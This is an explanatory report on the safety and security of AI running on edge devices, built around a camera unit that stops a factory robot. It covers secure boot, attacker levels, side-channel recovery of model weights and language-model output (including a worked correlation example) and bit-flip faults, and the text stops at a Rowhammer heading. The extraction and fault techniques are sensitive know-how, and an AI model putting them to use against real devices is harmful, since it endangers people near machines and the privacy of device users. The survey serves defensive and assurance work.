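# Safety and assurance of AI in embedded devices outside data centres

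## AI on devices outside the data centre: parts, attackers and safety terms

Edge AI means running a trained AI model on or near the device that uses its output, instead of sending the data to a remote data centre. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field's safety and security problems, counts everything from wearable gadgets to small data centres on factory sites as edge AI hardware. An edge device is a product that runs an AI model on its own hardware, close to the sensor or machine it serves. Security cameras, cars, warehouse robots and heart monitors can all be edge devices.

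Manufacturers build AI into devices because answers arrive sooner than they would from a data centre, the product keeps working when the network fails, and raw video never has to leave the building. But the model then runs in a place its maker does not control, and its output sometimes controls a heavy machine. Anyone who buys, certifies or stands near such a product needs to know what can go wrong with it and what evidence would show that it is safe enough.

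### A camera unit that stops a robot

A factory might use a robot arm to load parts in a marked area of the floor, called a cell, and replace the fence around the cell with an overhead camera unit. The unit contains an image sensor, a chip and a model trained to detect people. When a person enters the cell, the unit sends a stop signal and the robot brakes. Stopping the robot is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can lead directly to harm.

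Real systems come close to this. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research prototype, a camera and a person-detection model divide the floor into three zones. The arm runs at full speed while people are in the first zone, slows when someone enters the second and stops when someone enters the third. A conventional motion detector without AI backs up the model, mainly to detect people who are partly hidden or wearing protective gear that was absent from the training data. The institute calls the safety of AI components an open issue and has asked industry and certification bodies for comment. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) describes a certified fenceless system, already on sale, that measures distance with light pulses and slows, then stops, an existing industrial robot.

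An inference is one pass of new data through a trained model, and the camera unit performs many each second. First, the image sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. Preprocessing software then crops and shrinks the frame and rescales its brightness values to the range used in training. A mistake in preprocessing can make the model miss a person even if nobody has altered the model.

The model is a file that holds the structure of the network and its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers set by training. A program called the runtime loads the file into working memory and passes the arithmetic to an accelerator, a circuit that does many multiplications at once. The model outputs a list of boxes around detected objects, each with a label such as "person" and a score. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold and the box with the boundary of the cell. If a person is inside,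 the code changes the signal on an output wire, and the robot's controller applies the brakes. The brakes are the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world.

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, traces much the same path as far as the model's output. Industrial machines, unlike phones, have brakes to control, so their designs add stages after the model. In NVIDIA's description of its Halos system for robots, one component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. Another merges detections from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late. The stop signal comes from a short set of fixed rules on a part of the chip with its own power and clock. Safety engineers use the term runtime monitor for a separate, simpler component that checks a model's output during use and can switch to a safe action.

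### Three classes of hardware

The smallest edge devices use a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a processor, memory and connections for sensors. STMicroelectronics' product page *Achieve new performance levels in industrial and consumer applications with STM32N6* lists an 800 MHz processor, 4.2 megabytes of on-chip memory and an accelerator that reaches 600 billion operations a second. An earlier chip in the same family, without an accelerator, reached about 1 billion, according to STMicroelectronics. The increase made it feasible for microcontrollers to process camera images.

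A system-on-chip with a neural accelerator is larger. It puts several processors and the accelerator on one piece of silicon, uses external memory and usually runs a full operating system such as Linux. One example is NXP's i.MX 95, whose accelerator reaches 2 trillion operations a second. The distributor Avnet lists the industrial version's temperature range as −40°C in the surrounding air to 105°C inside the chip.

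The most powerful of the three is the embedded GPU, a graphics processor on a compact module. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Thor series at up to 2,070 trillion operations a second, with 128 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts. That speed assumes 4-bit numbers and a network with many zero weights that the chip can skip, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for the other two. These modules can run models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into robot movements. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced two smaller versions, due in early 2027, and a 4-billion-weight model for robots to run on board.

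A person detector for one camera could plausibly run on any of the three, though at lower resolution on the microcontroller. Quantisation makes this possible by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The usual method stores each weight *w* as a whole number *q*, with one shared scale *s*, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With 8 bits, *q* runs from −128 to 127. If *s* is 0.01, a weight of 0.3141 is stored as 31 and read back as 0.31.

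A network of 4 million weights takes 16 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 4 megabytes at 8 bits, which nearly fills the microcontroller's own memory. Computing with fewer bits is also faster. By NVIDIA's figures, Jetson Thor does twice as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. The drawback is rounding error. Each error is tiny, but a network adds up thousands of them, so a manufacturer who tested the 32-bit detector still has to test the lower-precision version that ships.

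### What the unit loses outside the data centre

A server in a data centre sits behind locked doors, with staff on call, backup power, cooling, a permanent network connection and a spare machine nearby. The camera unit hangs where a contractor with a screwdriver can reach it, and it shares its power supply with large motors. On a hot day, its chip may slow down to avoid overheating, which delays its results.

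Much of ordinary computer security now depends on a network connection. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out that disconnected devices cannot rely on live attack detection, policy updates or revocation (withdrawing trust from a key or device after a compromise). They have to check and enforce everything locally.

Replacement is slow too. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, compares office computing with operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. Control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some of it is in remote places. Its owners must test each software update thoroughly and may have to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. They often cannot reboot a faulty component, because the process it controls has to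 keep running.

Chip makers cater for such lifetimes. NXP promises to supply participating products for at least 10 years, and designated ones for cars, telecoms and medicine for at least 15. But a supply of chips does not guarantee security fixes for the software on them. The factory will also change over 15 years, with new lighting, work clothes and a new type of trolley. This produces drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from the data its makers used to build and test it.

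### How a device checks its own software

Firmware is the software, stored in a device, that starts the device and controls its hardware. Anyone who can replace the camera unit's firmware can make the unit always report that the cell is empty, no matter how good the model is.

Secure boot is the standard protection. The manufacturer signs each piece of software with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the software has not changed since. When the device powers on, it first runs a small program that the chip maker built into the silicon. This program checks the signature on the first stage of the firmware and starts that stage only if the signature is valid. That stage checks the next, and so on up to the operating system, the application and, in a careful design, the model file. The built-in program and the key material it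 uses form the root of trust, the part of the chip that all later checks depend on. A well-designed start-up also rejects old software versions, which can have valid signatures but known flaws.

Secure boot protects a device only during startup. For protection afterwards, many chips offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. The camera unit could keep the key to its encrypted model there, so that malicious software elsewhere on the chip could not simply copy the key.

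Remote attestation lets a remote party check what software a device has loaded. The device computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. A verifier, such as a manufacturer's server, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones and releases the model or its key only if it finds a match. Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US regard this check before release as the most useful job of a trusted execution environment (TEE) in edge AI (*Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges*, 2026). They also note that attestation covers only one moment, so evidence that the right model was in storage does not prove that a later inference used it.

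All of these mechanisms establish where software came from and whether anyone has altered it, but they cannot show that the software is sound. If the manufacturer's own release contains a hidden flaw, the camera unit will still find the signature valid and start. How well TEEs and attestation resist real attacks has to be measured.

### Four levels of attacker

"Secure" means little until somebody says against whom. Oesch and colleagues describe four attackers by the access each one has.

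- **A1, query access.** This attacker can choose what the sensor receives and observe what the device does in response. A visitor who walks past the robot cell in differently patterned jackets, watching when the arm slows, has this level of access.
- **A2, software control.** Here the attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected area. An infected maintenance laptop could bring this about.
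- **A3, a captured device.** The attacker holds a unit, perhaps a second-hand one, and can read its storage and try its debug connections. Side channels are also open: these are physical by-products of computing, such as power use or radio emission, that reveal what the chip computes. So is a limited amount of fault injection, the deliberate disturbance of a chip so that it computes wrongly or skips an instruction.
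- **A4, a laboratory.** In addition, the attacker can take the chip out of its package and place probes on its internal wiring.

The attacker classes are not strictly ordered by capability. An A2 attacker can carry out some fault attacks through software alone, without touching the device, while an A3 attacker who holds the unit does not automatically get into its TEE. Oesch and colleagues therefore want every security claim to include the attacker's budget: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. They treat a stolen signing key and a corrupted supplier as separate cases, which makes sense because either one lets an attacker issue software that passes every check just described.

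An A3 attacker can threaten a factory's cameras without touching them, because the captured unit need not be the one under attack. Someone can buy the same product, open it at home and take as long as they like over model extraction, which means recovering the weights, the structure or a working imitation of the model. Units with the same weights give the same answer to the same picture. The attacker can therefore use the private copy to design an adversarial example, an input with small, calculated changes that make a model err, and expect it to work on every unit sold with those weights.

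Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, measured the effect on image classifiers. Adversarial training, a common defence that adds such attack images to the training data, gave some protection when the attacker had no inside knowledge. It stopped none of the attacks designed on one device and used on identical devices. The researchers then gave each device its own altered version of the model. An attacker with the original model still succeeded about 80% of the time, while one with only another device's version succeeded about 46% of the time. Varying the models therefore helped, but the success rate remained high. The experiments changed pixels in standard test pictures. In a factory, a printed pattern would also have to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, so the percentages are better evidence for comparing identical and varied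 fleets than for estimating how often an attack would succeed in a robot cell.

Running different models on different devices does not protect them against a shared password or a common firmware bug. In 2021, attackers gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada. Oesch and colleagues attribute the breach to a lack of basic protections such as unique passwords and proper network controls. Revocation can cut a stolen device off from future updates, but the attacker keeps any model weights already extracted.

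### Safety, security and the conflict between them

Safety means protecting people from harm, whatever the cause, while security means protecting a system against deliberate interference. Dust on the camera lens is a safety problem that involves no attacker, and a competitor who copies the model breaches security without injuring anyone. An intruder who alters the weights so that the unit overlooks people creates both kinds of problem. To show that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, a manufacturer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. For an edge device, that argument has to cover deliberate attacks as well as accidental hazards such as dust.

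Security engineers usually speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the camera unit, confidentiality means that no unauthorised person reads the weights or the video, integrity means that nobody changes the model, the firmware or the stop signal, and availability means that the unit works whenever the robot does. Control engineers add timeliness, because a correct detection is useless after its deadline, the latest time at which a result is still safe to use. The machine-safety standard ISO 13855, explained in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, uses a walking speed of about 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, each extra tenth of a second brings a person 16 centimetres closer to the arm. Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a piece of software can take on given hardware, rather than its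 average speed.

For control systems, NIST puts human safety first, followed by protection of the process, whereas for ordinary IT it puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. Its guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

That rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Suppose the camera unit has a tamper alarm that makes the chip erase its keys and shut down when someone opens the case. This protects confidentiality well, because a thief gets nothing useful from the unit, but the safety of a person in the robot's cell then depends on how the controller responds to the loss of signal. If the unit sends a signal only when the robot should stop, the controller can't distinguish a dead unit from an empty cell, and the arm keeps moving at full speed even if someone is there. A loose screw or a hard knock could also trigger the alarm and have the same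 result.

The obvious fix is to reverse the signal, so that the robot arm moves only while the unit keeps reporting that the cell is clear, and stops when the reports stop. This is much better, but anyone who can set off the alarm can then halt production, and some devices have no safe "off" state. Oesch and colleagues give the example of a heart monitor that an attacker shuts down at a critical moment by triggering its tamper response.

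Needless stops can also lead workers to bypass safeguards. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by the German Social Accident Insurance, asked 839 people, most of them workplace-safety professionals, about machines in their companies between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, on 17.2% only for certain tasks and on the other 10% permanently. The task they named most often was clearing faults (63.3%). These figures are estimates from volunteers and concern conventional safeguards. Light barriers and similar devices, which are the most similar to the camera unit, were reported as bypassed least often. 14.9% of respondents said that workers bypass them frequently or permanently, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV attributes this to the devices getting in the way less. A camera unit that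 stops the line whenever its case rattles would lose that advantage, and workers might soon bypass it by bridging its output with a wire.

Other protections carry the same risk in milder forms. Encryption adds delay that may cause a missed deadline, and a start-up check that fails after an interrupted update leaves the cell without its camera. A verifier that wrongly quarantines a healthy unit disables a safety function. Oesch and colleagues list as an open research question what a device should be allowed to keep doing while nobody can verify it. A robot cell with a second, simpler detector, like the motion detection in Fraunhofer IKS's prototype, can at least fall back on that.

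## Laboratory measurements: reading models and private data from a chip's emissions

Even when the model file is encrypted and the model runs in a trusted execution environment, the chip has to compute on the unencrypted weights and input. This arithmetic draws current and gives off a weak electromagnetic signal. Someone who holds the device can record that signal with a small probe and try to recover the weights or input from it.

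Researchers have applied this idea to neural networks since at least 2018. They have recovered weights from the first layers of networks on commercial boards, and in October 2026 one group recovered words generated by a small language model. Recovering every weight of a modern network is a much larger task, and all these attacks depend on conditions a real attacker may be unable to arrange.

### Why the signal depends on the numbers

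A processor keeps its intermediate results in registers, which are small stores of bits. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 moves much more electric charge than leaving it unchanged, so an update that flips twelve bits draws slightly more power than one that flips two. The moving charge also changes the magnetic field around the chip.

Engineers predict the size of this effect with the Hamming distance, HD(*a*, *b*), which is the number of bit positions in which two successive values differ. Going from 0011 to 0101 flips two bits, so the distance is 2. A simpler measure, the Hamming weight, is the number of ones in a single value.

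One such count says little, because many different numbers produce it. The attacker gets further by watching the same secret weight meet thousands of different known inputs. A neural network adds up products one after another:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ, with *s*₀ = 0

Here *x*ⱼ is an input, *w*ⱼ a weight and *s*ⱼ the partial sum so far. If the attacker knows the input and the previous partial sum, only the weight is missing. They guess a value for it, calculate the new partial sum for every recorded inference, and predict how many bits flipped each time. Then they compare the predictions *h* with the measurements *t*, using the ordinary correlation coefficient:

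ρ = Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² × Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²]

A bar marks an average. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 when predictions and measurements are unrelated. The attacker keeps the guess with the highest coefficient, uses it to calculate the next partial sum, and moves on to the next weight.

Suppose the secret weight is 3, the only candidates are 1, 3 and 5, and the register starts at zero. The prediction is then the number of ones in the binary form of *w* × *x*.

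| Input *x* | Measured signal | Prediction if *w* = 1 | Prediction if *w* = 3 | Prediction if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation | | 0.27 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

The guess of 3 scores highest by a wide margin, but a guess of 6 would have scored the same, because doubling a binary number shifts its ones without adding any. Later partial sums include other products, so they can distinguish between guesses that tie here.

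The attack is feasible because it recovers one weight at a time. Nine 8-bit weights have 2⁷² possible combinations, but guessing them in turn takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. A real chip differs from the toy example mainly in its noise. Thousands of other circuits switch at the same moment, so the attacker needs thousands or millions of measurements instead of four.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

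Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek introduced this way of recovering a network's weights in *CSI NN* (2019). They attacked microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz, which do one calculation at a time, so each multiplication has its own stretch of the recording. They recovered the number and type of layers, the number of neurons, the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) and seven bits of the 32-bit weights, according to a review by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024). The attack required opening the chip's package, which puts it closer to Oesch and colleagues' laboratory attacker (A4) than to someone with a captured device (A3). *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that simple power and timing measurements were later enough to recover a model on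 three types of microcontroller.

Graphics processors are harder targets because they run many calculations in parallel. An attacker also needs to know the network's structure before guessing any weights. For well-known designs, finding the structure seems easier than recovering the weights. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) told 15 popular image networks apart on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano from a single recording each, mostly by the pattern and length of the signal. They had slowed the graphics processor to 76 MHz, and they trained and tested their classifier on the same board.

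In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues went on to recover weights from graphics processors running at full speed. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, both running a version of EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's structure and its inputs, and has an identical board to practise on. The attacker can load chosen weights onto the practice board to find out when each weight affects the signal in a recording. The researchers removed the heatsinks but left the chip packages intact.

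On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit, with about 35,000 candidate values for each. The attack needed up to 20 million measurements, which took ten days to record and another day or two to synchronise. It recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. On the Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, recording and synchronisation took a day each. Recovering a weight took about 300,000 measurements on average and at most 3 million. The attack recovered 316 parameters there, all from the first layer.

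The researchers stopped there because the Orin Nano's later layers combine four weights in one instruction. Guessing all four at once raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion, unless the attacker can find inputs that cancel out three of them. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but this advice is of little use to a manufacturer that sells the board inside a product.

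### Google's Edge TPU

The evidence on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator with a fixed set of operations, is thinner. A group at North Carolina State University published TPUXtract in 2025, an attack that extracts hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the types and sizes of a network's layers. That is less than extracting the weights. The group's later paper, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), *No TPU Left Behind*, is mainly about a defence, but it also explains how to test whether the chip leaks at all. The tester records the signal while the chip processes one fixed input many times, records it again with random inputs, and compares the averages:

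*t* = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/*N*_f + σ_r²/*N*_r)

Here μ, σ² and *N* are the mean, the variance and the number of recordings, and the subscripts mark the fixed and random sets. By convention, a *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 means that the signal depends on the data. Kurian and colleagues count it as a success that their defence brings the score below 4.5, so the unprotected chip evidently leaks.

A chip's failure in a leakage test does not prove that anyone can recover a model's weights from the leak. The closest evidence that this is possible comes from attacks that recovered 8-bit weights from accelerators built on reprogrammable chips. The BarraCUDA paper lists three such attacks, two on chips running at 25 MHz and one on a chip running at 320 MHz.

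### Kraken: tensor cores up close, and a desktop card at one metre

Newer graphics processors do much of their AI arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) reported the first recovery of weights from tensor cores. The researchers again targeted the Orin Nano, now running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network.

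They made better use of each recording in two ways. The processor runs its threads in groups of 32, and a group multiplies the same weight by several inputs at the same moment. Instead of predicting the bit flips of one thread, they added up the flips of all the registers that depend on that weight:

*P* = Σ HD(old partial sum, new partial sum)

An image network also reuses each weight many times across a picture, so a single recording offers several separate chances to observe the same weight. Combining three of these observations reduced the number of measurements needed to recover one weight to about 10,000.

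The average number of measurements per weight is less clear, since the paper gives both 300,000 and 100,000. It gives "millions" for BarraCUDA, but BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was about 300,000. The improvement in the average may therefore be small, although Kraken achieved it on faster and more parallel circuits. The attack also relied on chosen inputs, which made each result depend on one weight instead of four.

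The same paper reports a far-field experiment whose results are easy to over-interpret. The researchers placed an antenna 100 cm from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, behind a pane of glass. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. From 2 million recordings, they tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. Among 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

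So some information about the weights reaches an antenna a metre away, but Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting it "is not yet practical". Without the seven known weights, each recovery could take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses and would require the attacker to hold the other seven products constant, which is difficult in a language model. The number of words generated was much easier to detect, because each word produces a visible block in the signal.

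### What a whole model would cost

At BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes of computing per 8-bit weight, extracting five million weights (EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million) would take about 48 years on one worker, or about 17 days on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues considered full extraction beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

This estimate is too favourable to the attacker. It assumes that a thousand workers can divide the weights freely, but each guess depends on the preceding partial sum, so the attacker must recover the weights that feed one output, known as a kernel, in order. At five minutes per weight, a kernel of 1,152 weights takes four days however many workers are available, and the next layer can't start until the current one is finished.

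The estimate also assumes that deep layers are as easy as the first. BarraCUDA's researchers expected the number of measurements to stay the same from layer to layer. In November 2026 three of them took part in a study that found otherwise. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated attacks on trained networks with perfect, noise-free measurements. Under those conditions, fewer than ten measurements reveal the full key of AES, a standard encryption method. The networks needed far more, even for a copy that only had to match the original's accuracy:

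| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free measurements for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, so depth appears to determine how difficult the attack is. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with depth. The unsuccessful attempt on ResNet-18 cost over $5,000 in computing.

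They give two reasons. The first is that correlation needs varied data, but a network discards detail as data passes through it, so a deep neuron may receive only a few different values, many of them zero. The second is rounding. A 16-bit number between 8 and 16 can only change in steps of about 0.008, so adding 0.003 to it changes nothing. As the partial sum grows, the correct weight and its nearest neighbours more often give the same result, and then no measurement can tell them apart. Even 150,000 perfect measurements did not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

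Real measurements are noisy. When Qaiss and colleagues set the noise to match BarraCUDA's recordings, the first layer alone needed more than ten million measurements.

Accounts differ on whether anyone has extracted a complete model. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) write in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models from an AI accelerator through its power consumption. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered all the layers of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device. Both could be right if the models NNLeak extracted were shallow.

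Many attackers do not need an exact copy, however, and small errors tend to do less damage than earlier work suggested. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues added random errors to the weights of MobileNet, a compact image network, and found that the altered weights had to correlate with the originals at 0.9994 to keep accuracy above 77.8%. They put the best attacks at 99.75%. The later simulations indicate that errors from an actual extraction tend to fade, because rounding removes small differences and the network's activation functions turn many wrong values into zero, just as they would the right ones.

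An attacker can also use a partial copy of a model by keeping the early layers, which are the easiest to recover, and retraining the rest on their own data. Qaiss and colleagues found that this takes less training data than starting from scratch, and that adversarial examples designed using the resulting model fool the original more often. For the camera unit in the robot cell, this matters more than commercial theft, because an attacker who wants the unit to overlook a person does not need an exact copy of its weights.

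### Why fine-tuned models may be cheaper to copy

Many products use a public model that the manufacturer has adjusted for its own task. An attacker can download the public part and needs to recover only the adjustment. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the public weights *W*₀ as they are and trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

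A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. At five minutes per number, one worker would need about 114 days for *A* and *B*, compared with 40 years for the full matrix.

Horvath and colleagues propose this shortcut in the Kraken paper but do not carry out a complete recovery. It works best when the device stores *B* and *A* separately. If the manufacturer adds the product of *B* and *A* to *W*₀ before shipping, the chip never handles them separately, and the attacker has to infer them from weights of the combined matrix, which rounding makes harder. The attacker must also work out which public model the device uses. The shortcut doesn't help if the manufacturer trained the model from scratch.

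### Reading words from a language model on a Raspberry Pi

Manufacturers often promote local processing as a way to keep conversations private. In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues tested this claim in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, using a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running a version of Llama 3.2 1B. They tried to recover the user's data rather than the model's weights, which are public.

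A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it condenses everything so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. It then multiplies this by a large matrix to get a score for every token it knows:

*z* = *W* × *h*

In this model, *h* has 2,048 numbers and *z* has 128,256. The multiplication is long, happens at every step and depends on the word about to appear, so it makes a good target.

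The researchers had the model say 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", and made 2,415 recordings of each. They turned the recordings into images of frequency over time and trained an image classifier on 70% of them. The classifier identified the correct word in 97.2% of the recordings not used for training. With only 250 training recordings per word, its accuracy was still 89%.

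Real conversations use more than 50 different words, so a second attack estimated the hidden state itself and used the public matrix to score the whole vocabulary. For words used in training, the right token ranked first 94.3% of the time. The researchers then improved the method for words absent from training and tested it on 25 of them. The right token was among the top 100 in 67% of recordings, with a median rank of 54, but almost never in the top five. An attacker could therefore narrow down the subject, which may be harmful if it is an illness, but could rarely identify the exact word.

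The third attack tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from the estimated hidden state. Over 1,024 prompts, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning, and 88.7% contained the right keyword. These results are less alarming than they seem because every prompt asked the model only to say "hello" followed by one keyword. The reconstruction model had not seen that exact wording in training, so it did recover the sense of the request, but the test included no questions that a patient might actually ask.

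The set-up also made the attack easier. The researchers fixed the processor's clock at a speed that made the multiplication last longer, and used a signal from their own software to mark where it began. The keyword was always the second word of the answer. Training and test recordings came from the same collection, so the results do not show how well a classifier trained on one board would work on another board or day. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would face changing clock speeds and differences between sessions, and suggest ways to handle both, such as training on recordings from several sessions.

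### Which conditions hold outside a laboratory

How practical these attacks are depends on what the attacker wants. Someone stealing weights can buy a unit, remove its heatsink and record its emissions for a long time. But reading a patient's conversation requires measuring the patient's own device while it is in use.

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues list the assumptions behind attacks on weights. The attacker can get close to the chip, can record and analyse its signal, has an identical device for practice, and knows the network's structure and the exact inputs. The target has no countermeasures. Several of these assumptions are realistic for a mass-produced camera unit. For example, anyone can buy two units and practise on one. Repetition is not a serious obstacle either, because a camera that processes 30 frames a second performs 2.6 million inferences a day and would reach the 20 million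 used in BarraCUDA in about eight days.

Assuming that the attacker knows the network's structure is reasonable if the manufacturer used a standard network, but less so if it designed its own. In the review, two layers that differed only in kernel shape produced almost the same signals, apart from a slight difference in timing. An attacker who assumes the usual shape could get the structure wrong, which would make every later guess less reliable.

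On a sealed product, the hardest condition to meet is probably knowing the exact numbers that enter the model's first layer. Sensor noise and preprocessing change a picture held in front of the lens before it reaches that layer. The attacker would have to feed in data electronically or run their own software on the unit, which secure boot is meant to prevent. An attacker who can do either may find it easier to copy the model from storage or memory.

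Leaving out countermeasures is the manufacturer's choice. Shuffling the order of the multiplications or masking the values with random numbers makes these attacks harder but slows the computation.

To read private data, an attacker needs time near a particular device. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. This is plausible for an insider but much less so for a passer-by, because the Raspberry Pi recordings were made with a probe placed against the circuit board, directly behind the processor.

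The small set of possible answers, however, may be realistic for some products. In their own experiment, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues identified with 88.6% accuracy which of ten handwritten digits a chip was processing, without using any knowledge of the network's structure or weights. A medical device that reports one of a few dozen findings also gives an attacker a short list to choose from, unlike a chatbot, which can say almost anything.

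## Fault experiments: corrupted weights and bypassed start-up checks

Unlike recording a chip's emissions, causing a fault changes the chip's computation. Some faults change a stored weight, so the camera unit runs a different model from the one its manufacturer tested. Others make a processor skip an instruction, which is most dangerous during start-up, when one instruction can determine whether unsigned software runs.

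### What one wrong bit does

The damage depends on how the device stores its numbers. 16-bit floating point, a common format for weights, uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*:

value = ±2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *m*/1024)

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top bit flips, the field holds 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to only about 0.5005. Most trained weights are well below 1 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it can make almost any of them far too large.

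In an 8-bit integer format, flipping one bit changes the stored whole number by at most 128. With a scale of 0.01, the worst flip would change a weight of 0.31 (stored as 31) to −0.97 (stored as −97). That is still an ordinary value for a weight, and a network that adds up thousands of products can usually tolerate the error.

### Random faults and error-correcting memory

Some bit flips are random. A neutron from cosmic radiation can upset a memory cell, heat makes cells lose their charge faster, and ageing slows transistors until a result arrives too late. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen and compare the estimate with the failure rate that a safety standard permits. A deliberate fault may look the same in memory, but an attacker chooses when it happens and, as far as the hardware allows, where, so a failure rate is of little use for judging the risk of an attack.

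The usual protection is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. *GPUThor* (2026), a study of attacks on graphics memory, describes a common version that adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data. This version can correct any single flipped bit in each group, and can detect but not correct any two. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, and the memory may then "correct" the wrong bit.

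Error correction works well against radiation. *Trikarenos* (2024) exposed an embedded chip to a beam of neutrons similar to those that reach the ground, but about a billion times as intense. The test recorded 18,786 memory errors, each a single flipped bit, and the chip corrected them all.

The measurements also allow a rough estimate for normal use. The chip industry's reference level for New York is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre an hour. At that level, 4.2 megabytes of equally sensitive memory, the amount in the STM32N6 microcontroller, would have about one bit flip every 24 years. The owner of one camera could ignore that, but a manufacturer with 10,000 units in use should expect about one flip a day across the fleet.

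ECC protects only data in the memory it covers, so it misses errors in the circuits that do the arithmetic. Google put one of its data-centre AI chips in a proton beam and found wrong results with no matching memory-error alert. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) attributes most of the processor's random errors to its logic and on-chip memory.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports a test on an embedded chip in which an accelerator without added protection classified pictures from a set of ten under a proton beam. It once assigned 39 inputs in a row to a category that matched none of the ten pictures. The answers kept arriving at the normal rate, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. This failure would be dangerous in a safety function, because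 a camera unit could keep reporting an empty cell and a monitor that only checks whether reports arrive would not detect the fault. An occasional test picture with a known answer would probably expose it.

The cause is harder to establish. All nine failures in the experiment began while a wide beam covered the external memory and other parts of the board, and none began under a narrow beam centred on the chip. That suggests a fault outside the accelerator but doesn't identify it. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) says that beam tests in general are realistic, but engineers can observe few signals inside the chip and so learn little about how a fault spreads. Simulated faults are less realistic, but engineers can trace their spread more easily.

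### Rowhammer: flipping bits from software

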